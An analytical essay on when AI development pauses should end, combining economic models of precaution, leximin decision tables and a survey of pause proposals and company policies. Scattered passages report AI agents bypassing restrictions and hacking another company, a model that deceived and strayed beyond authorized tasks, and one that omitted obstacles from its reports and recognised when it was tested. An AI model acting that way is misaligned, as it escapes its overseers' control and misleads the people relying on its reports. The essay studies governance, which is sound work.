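Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how an agreed pause between two countries erodes. The follower is six months behind, and both countries' computing power doubles every six months even while they keep to the agreement. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader. After 24 months it would need only 5.74, so the leader would have less time to respond. The countries must therefore monitor each other more and more closely, until monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In Gan's illustrative calibration, this happens after 18.9 months. Verified safety research on both sides postpones it to 25.5 months, and halving the cost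 of monitoring postpones it to 31.8. Different assumed payoffs would change these dates but not the direction of the effect.

Growing computing power also helps a developer who waits. In Gan's model of risk ceilings, a laboratory that starts a year late can repeat the original development path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

The opposite risk is that a pause becomes permanent. *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (Martimort and Guillouet, 2020) gives the example of Austria, which banned nuclear power in 1978, arguably before greenhouse gases were a strong public concern. If a constitution contains such a ban, new evidence may not be enough to overturn it. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad's similar point that a society cannot quickly undo its investment in pollution control if it learns that the damage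 is low. In Kolstad's model, this kind of irreversibility makes early precaution a mistake.

In the example with safe and unsafe states, if a pause may become permanent, an outcome worth 4, an expected-utility planner still waits unless the chance of this is above 75%. If the pause may instead break down with catastrophic results, the planner waits only if the chance of a breakdown is below 25%.

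Leximin ignores both chances. Permanence makes no difference to it, because 4 is still better than 0, unless the planner counts a permanent pause as a catastrophe. But a possible breakdown reverses its choice. There are now four states:

| | Safe, holds | Safe, breaks | Unsafe, holds | Unsafe, breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume now | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then resume if safe | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

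Both k and m are 1. The third-worst outcome is 9 for resuming and 4 for waiting, so the planner resumes, even if a breakdown is very unlikely. Leximin can therefore end a pause because of an unlikely danger in waiting, as well as prolong one because of an unlikely danger in resuming.

### When does a fixed cap help?

A government that expects to change its mind might bind itself in advance. Martimort and Guillouet study capping a risky activity at a level that nobody can adjust for a fixed period, as with the four-year ban on growing genetically modified crops that Switzerland adopted in 2017. In their model, a decision-maker chooses at each moment how much of the activity to allow. A catastrophe may happen at any time, at a low rate until the accumulated activity passes a tipping point and at a higher rate from then on. After that point, more activity does no further harm, so the decision-maker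 has no reason to limit it.

If the decision-maker knows where the tipping point is, or notices when it has passed, the best plan is time-consistent and a cap can only do harm. If it passes unnoticed, the best plan in Guillouet and Martimort's model is not time-consistent, because the decision-maker later wants to allow more activity than planned. A fixed cap at the start then helps if the tipping point is unlikely to come early, because without one the decision-maker would begin with too much activity and cut back later. The drawback is that the cap cannot respond to how much activity has accumulated. *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2019), an earlier draft, concluded that a fixed commitment is never optimal, so the case for a cap is delicate.

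The inconsistency arises when a decision-maker looks only at the accumulated activity and ignores that no catastrophe has happened yet, which is evidence that the tipping point is still ahead. A decision-maker who also tracks this evidence can follow the best plan without any commitment. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024) shows that successive decision-makers can do so too, provided they can observe what their predecessors did. If they cannot, they are too cautious instead of too bold.

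The most recent version, *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), applies this to a series of office-holders who each begin with the same fixed belief. Suppose that the tipping point either was passed at the start or lies far ahead, each with probability 50%, and that passing it brings a catastrophe at a rate of 0.2 a year. After five years without a catastrophe, the probability that the tipping point was passed at the start should fall to about 27%. An office-holder who still believes it is 50% sees less point in restraint, because the damage may already be done. An early cap can improve matters when office-holders are too pessimistic in this sense, while a minimum level of activity may be better when they are too optimistic. Guillouet and Martimort add that independent agencies with long horizons have less need of blunt caps, because they preserve what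 earlier office-holders learned.

A leximin planner with a fixed list doesn't have this problem. States in which it is already too late are among the c states, so they give the planner no reason to resume.

A cap can also move with the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator facing a firm that may know more about a technology and care less about its harms. People learn about the technology both by scaling it up, which they cannot undo, and by waiting. The regulator caps how far the firm may have scaled up by each date, and adjusts later caps as news arrives. This rule gives the best guarantee against whatever the firm might know or want. If the technology has finitely many levels, it is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator will never have reason to replace. The worst case here concerns the firm, while the regulator still uses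 probabilities for whether the technology is dangerous. The cap can therefore rise when a danger becomes unlikely, even if no one has ruled it out.

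## What do proposals to pause or slow AI say about resuming?

Proposals to pause AI usually describe how the pause should start in more detail than how it should end. Those that give an end condition may end the pause on a set date, once a risk has been ruled out, once the risk is judged low enough, or by political decision. A leximin planner can include some of these conditions in a plan and later act on them, but others can be used only by a planner who assigns probabilities.

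### A minimum of six months

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and to use that time to agree on safety protocols with outside experts. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

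"Pause Giant AI Experiments", a 2023 open letter, called for a pause of at least six months, which sets an earliest date for resuming but no condition. The signatories also wrote that laboratories should develop powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. A laboratory that reached the seventh month without agreed protocols could have cited the letter to justify either resuming or waiting.

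No laboratory faced this problem, because none paused. In July 2023 Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced a new AI company, xAI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has since written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense back then" because it was unclear what anyone would do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so there was little about their alignment to study. He thinks today's models are different and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

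### A ban until scientists agree

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which now has more than 71,000 signatories, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It sets no end date for the prohibition, which is to be "not lifted before" there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for lifting the ban, so a government could keep it after both are met and still act in line with the statement.

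*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes how such a prohibition could work as a treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, monitor smaller runs down to 10²², and restrict research that makes AI more capable. The halt could last for decades.

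Scher and colleagues intend the treaty to last until AI development is "no longer catastrophically dangerous". They leave the details open, but suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
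- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with caution.

World leaders could add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment.

Formally, though, the halt ends by political decision. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can amend the treaty by consensus, and a conference reviews the treaty every three years. If the council does nothing, the restrictions continue. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that a country can withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which the others may act to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence.

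The two countries can therefore lift the restrictions only if both agree, but either can leave on its own. If the United States wanted to resume and China disagreed, the United States could not relax the main limits, but it could give notice that it was leaving. The draft also binds later governments to some extent. Scher and colleagues say it would allow a long halt even if world leaders later came to think a shorter one was acceptable.

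### Calls without an end condition

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill after OpenAI's AI agents had bypassed their restrictions and hacked into another company. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) calls for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The ban rules out resuming. The announcement gives no condition for ending the pause, although the word "pause" implies that it will end. A later Congress could lift the pause after one year or keep it for twenty without contradicting the announcement.

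*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It says society may need "the option to buy time". It does not ask for a pause, so the question of resuming would arise only if someone used that option. But the tools would affect which conditions for resuming are possible. For instance, a government can't make its own restart depend on what rivals do unless it can verify what they are doing.

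### Waiting periods

Amodei wants to slow development without halting it. In September 2026 he proposed that companies take "adequate time" to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no condition for resuming.

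The November essay does propose a waiting period. When a company has a significantly more capable new model, the law would initially bar it, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using that model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

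Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, shorter than the recommended 60 to 90. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei presented this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors. Unlike a voluntary wait, a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so the gap is not in itself an inconsistency.

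Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

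Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate how far each of these measures would delay the full automation of AI research. The median estimates are about two months for a wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every model improvement from January 2027, and about two weeks for a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress. Delaying pretraining by six weeks is estimated to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland stresses that the estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait is highly uncertain and thinks the pretraining estimate is slightly too low.

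Lifland prefers pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiating a slowdown with China. Under this plan, if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing. The pause can therefore end because of bad news as well as good news.

| Proposal | What would end the restraint | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | At least six months, and confidence that risks are manageable | Date; risk low enough |
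| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Risk low enough; political decision |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Development no longer catastrophically dangerous, and agreement in the council | Risk low enough; political decision |
| Sanders's pause | Not stated | None |
| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency lengthens it | Date; political decision |
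| Anthropic's pretraining delay | January, if the company is satisfied | Date; risk low enough |
| Lifland's pause | High confidence in safety, or failed talks | Risk low enough; political decision |

### Excluding a risk or making it small

None of these proposals clearly requires anyone to rule out a risk, though some of the wording could mean that. For example, a consensus that development "will be done safely" might mean that scientists have ruled out every catastrophic failure, or only that they think such a failure is very unlikely.

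On the first reading, a leximin planner could adopt the condition and honour it, but scientists would probably never meet it. On the second reading, scientists might meet the condition, but leximin does not discount a catastrophe for being unlikely. The planner would therefore have promised to lift the ban in circumstances where leximin might require keeping it.

The arguments for the proposals suggest the second reading, and none appeals to maximin or leximin. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and point out that societies already guard against dangers hundreds of times less likely. They want world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths by their likelihood and consequences. Amodei writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", but that the right choices can make them very small. The *Statement on Superintelligence*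 and the July letter don't name a decision rule. Someone could support any of these measures on leximin grounds, but that would be a new argument.

### Can a leximin planner keep to a date?

Waiting until a set date does not by itself make resuming safer, though a date is easy to write into a plan. Suppose a company can use a new model for AI research at once, wait 60 days while evaluators test it, or never use it. In the last column of this example, if the company never uses the model, a rival gets ahead, with catastrophic results.

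| | Safe | Fault that tests find | Fault that tests miss | Safe, but rival gets ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use at once | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait 60 days, then use unless tests find a fault | 8 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Never use | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The outcomes, sorted from worst to best, are (0, 0, 9, 9) for using the model at once, (0, 5, 7, 8) for waiting 60 days and (0, 4, 4, 4) for never using it. Leximin selects the wait. If the tests find nothing, the outcomes are then (0, 7, 8) for using the model and (0, 4, 4) for never using it, so the planner uses it on the planned date.

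The result depends on the danger from the rival. Without the last column, never using the model guarantees 4, and the planner would not use it after either 60 or 600 days. Splitting the faults that tests miss into two kinds would also reverse the result.

Time can also help if people use it to fix problems. Amodei says that Anthropic is spending its six weeks mainly improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If better security made theft impossible, not just less likely, a state in which theft would have caused a catastrophe in November would no longer lead to one in January.

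### Decisions left to politicians

A plan to pause "until the council decides" leaves the choice to the council without specifying what it will be. If the planner is the council, this is not yet a plan. If the planner instead answers to the council, the planner can list the council's possible decisions as events and prepare a response to each.

A favourable vote would not show whether alignment is hard, however, so a leximin planner would still face the same catastrophic states. It could require public support before resuming, but could not count that support as a reason to resume.

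Failed negotiations are different, because they can rule out the states in which a joint pause would have held. If extending the pause avoided catastrophe only in those states, the planner would lose its main reason to extend. A leximin planner could therefore include something like Lifland's second exit in its plan and later take it. But it would need to state in advance what counts as failure, because "seems determined to race" leaves much to the judgement of whoever is in office.

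### OpenAI's shelved model

When a company restarts after a delay, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether it is following its plan, changing its standard or reacting to something new, as two recent cases show.

Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

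This looks like a planned response, because OpenAI had a standard, one model failed it, and the company released another model. If OpenAI had lowered the standard between September and November, that would be a changed rule, but the public reports do not show that it did. OpenAI says stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

The release still rested on a judgement that the risk was low enough. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the new model did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results weaker evidence of how it will behave outside tests. A planner who required tests to rule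 out a failure before release would have had no grounds to release it.

### Anthropic's changing commitment to halt

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company thinks its models need as they become more capable. The first version, published in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

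The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept a commitment to pause training until the required security was in place. It also said that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed the same capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. Time reported that month that Anthropic now promised to delay development if it both considered itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

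Anthropic changed its rule when it rewrote its policy in 2026, whereas using the exception in the 2023 policy would have been a planned response. Anthropic said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. But the previous version had provided for reckless competitors, so this situation was hardly unforeseen. No halt was in force, so the change did not restart anything, but it removed an instruction that might have required a halt later, when following it would have been expensive.

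The delay announced in November 2026 was a change in the stricter direction. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for training its next models. Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. But in his September essay he gives two recent reasons for more caution: the speed at which AI had been helping to build new AI since the summer, and the incident with OpenAI's agents. Anthropic seems to have adopted the higher standard because of new information, and to have delayed training because of that standard.

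Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how significant the delay was. One asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public deception.

Outsiders will face the same difficulty again in January. They will be able to see whether Anthropic has started pretraining, but not whether it has met the new standard, because only Anthropic can judge whether it is "satisfied with its progress". The evaluators who now work inside the company could help if they knew the standard in advance and could publish what they found.

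### Would a pause last too long or end too soon?

Some critics worry that a pause would never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that a pause could last far longer than its supporters intend. He argued that as computing became cheaper and algorithms better, governments would need ever stronger powers to enforce the pause, perhaps amounting to a world government, and that those powers would themselves be dangerous.

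In many versions of Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, the best course is to develop a highly capable system quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

Scher and colleagues think ending a pause too soon is the greater danger. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that nobody knows how hard alignment is. They also do not expect partial pauses to hold. If only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, other developers would probably catch up in a couple of years.

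Better algorithms would make even a global pause harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. Their draft leaves clusters of up to 16 advanced AI chips unmonitored, and each of these chips has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, inspectors would have to monitor individual home computers within five years to maintain the same level of control. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training, although research is harder to monitor.

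Others doubt that a slowdown would begin. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that a pause was "literally impossible" and that Elon Musk would never slow down. Yet *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. Anthropic's delay also shows that a leading company can postpone some of its work, at least for a few weeks. Neither fact shows that companies would keep to a pause if it meant losing their position. Outlook Business quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accusing Anthropic of warning about disaster and then racing ahead.

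Writers also disagree about who should judge when it is safe to go on. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the best practice that Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a delay that ends when a company meets its own standard will end too soon, even if the company keeps its word.

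In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, thinks there is a strong case for "building the brakes", so that humanity could stop if the evidence showed that it had to. He also warns that restraint could concentrate power, help authoritarian states or provoke a backlash, and that improving algorithms may limit how long it can last.

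Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which simply halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Green-lighting is harder to arrange between countries, because they might have to share algorithms and other secrets to evaluate each other's systems. Carlsmith warns that if a halt can't last long, questions about green-lighting could become urgent quite quickly. Governments that had agreed only on the halt, because it was easier, would then have to negotiate the terms for resuming while the pause was breaking down.
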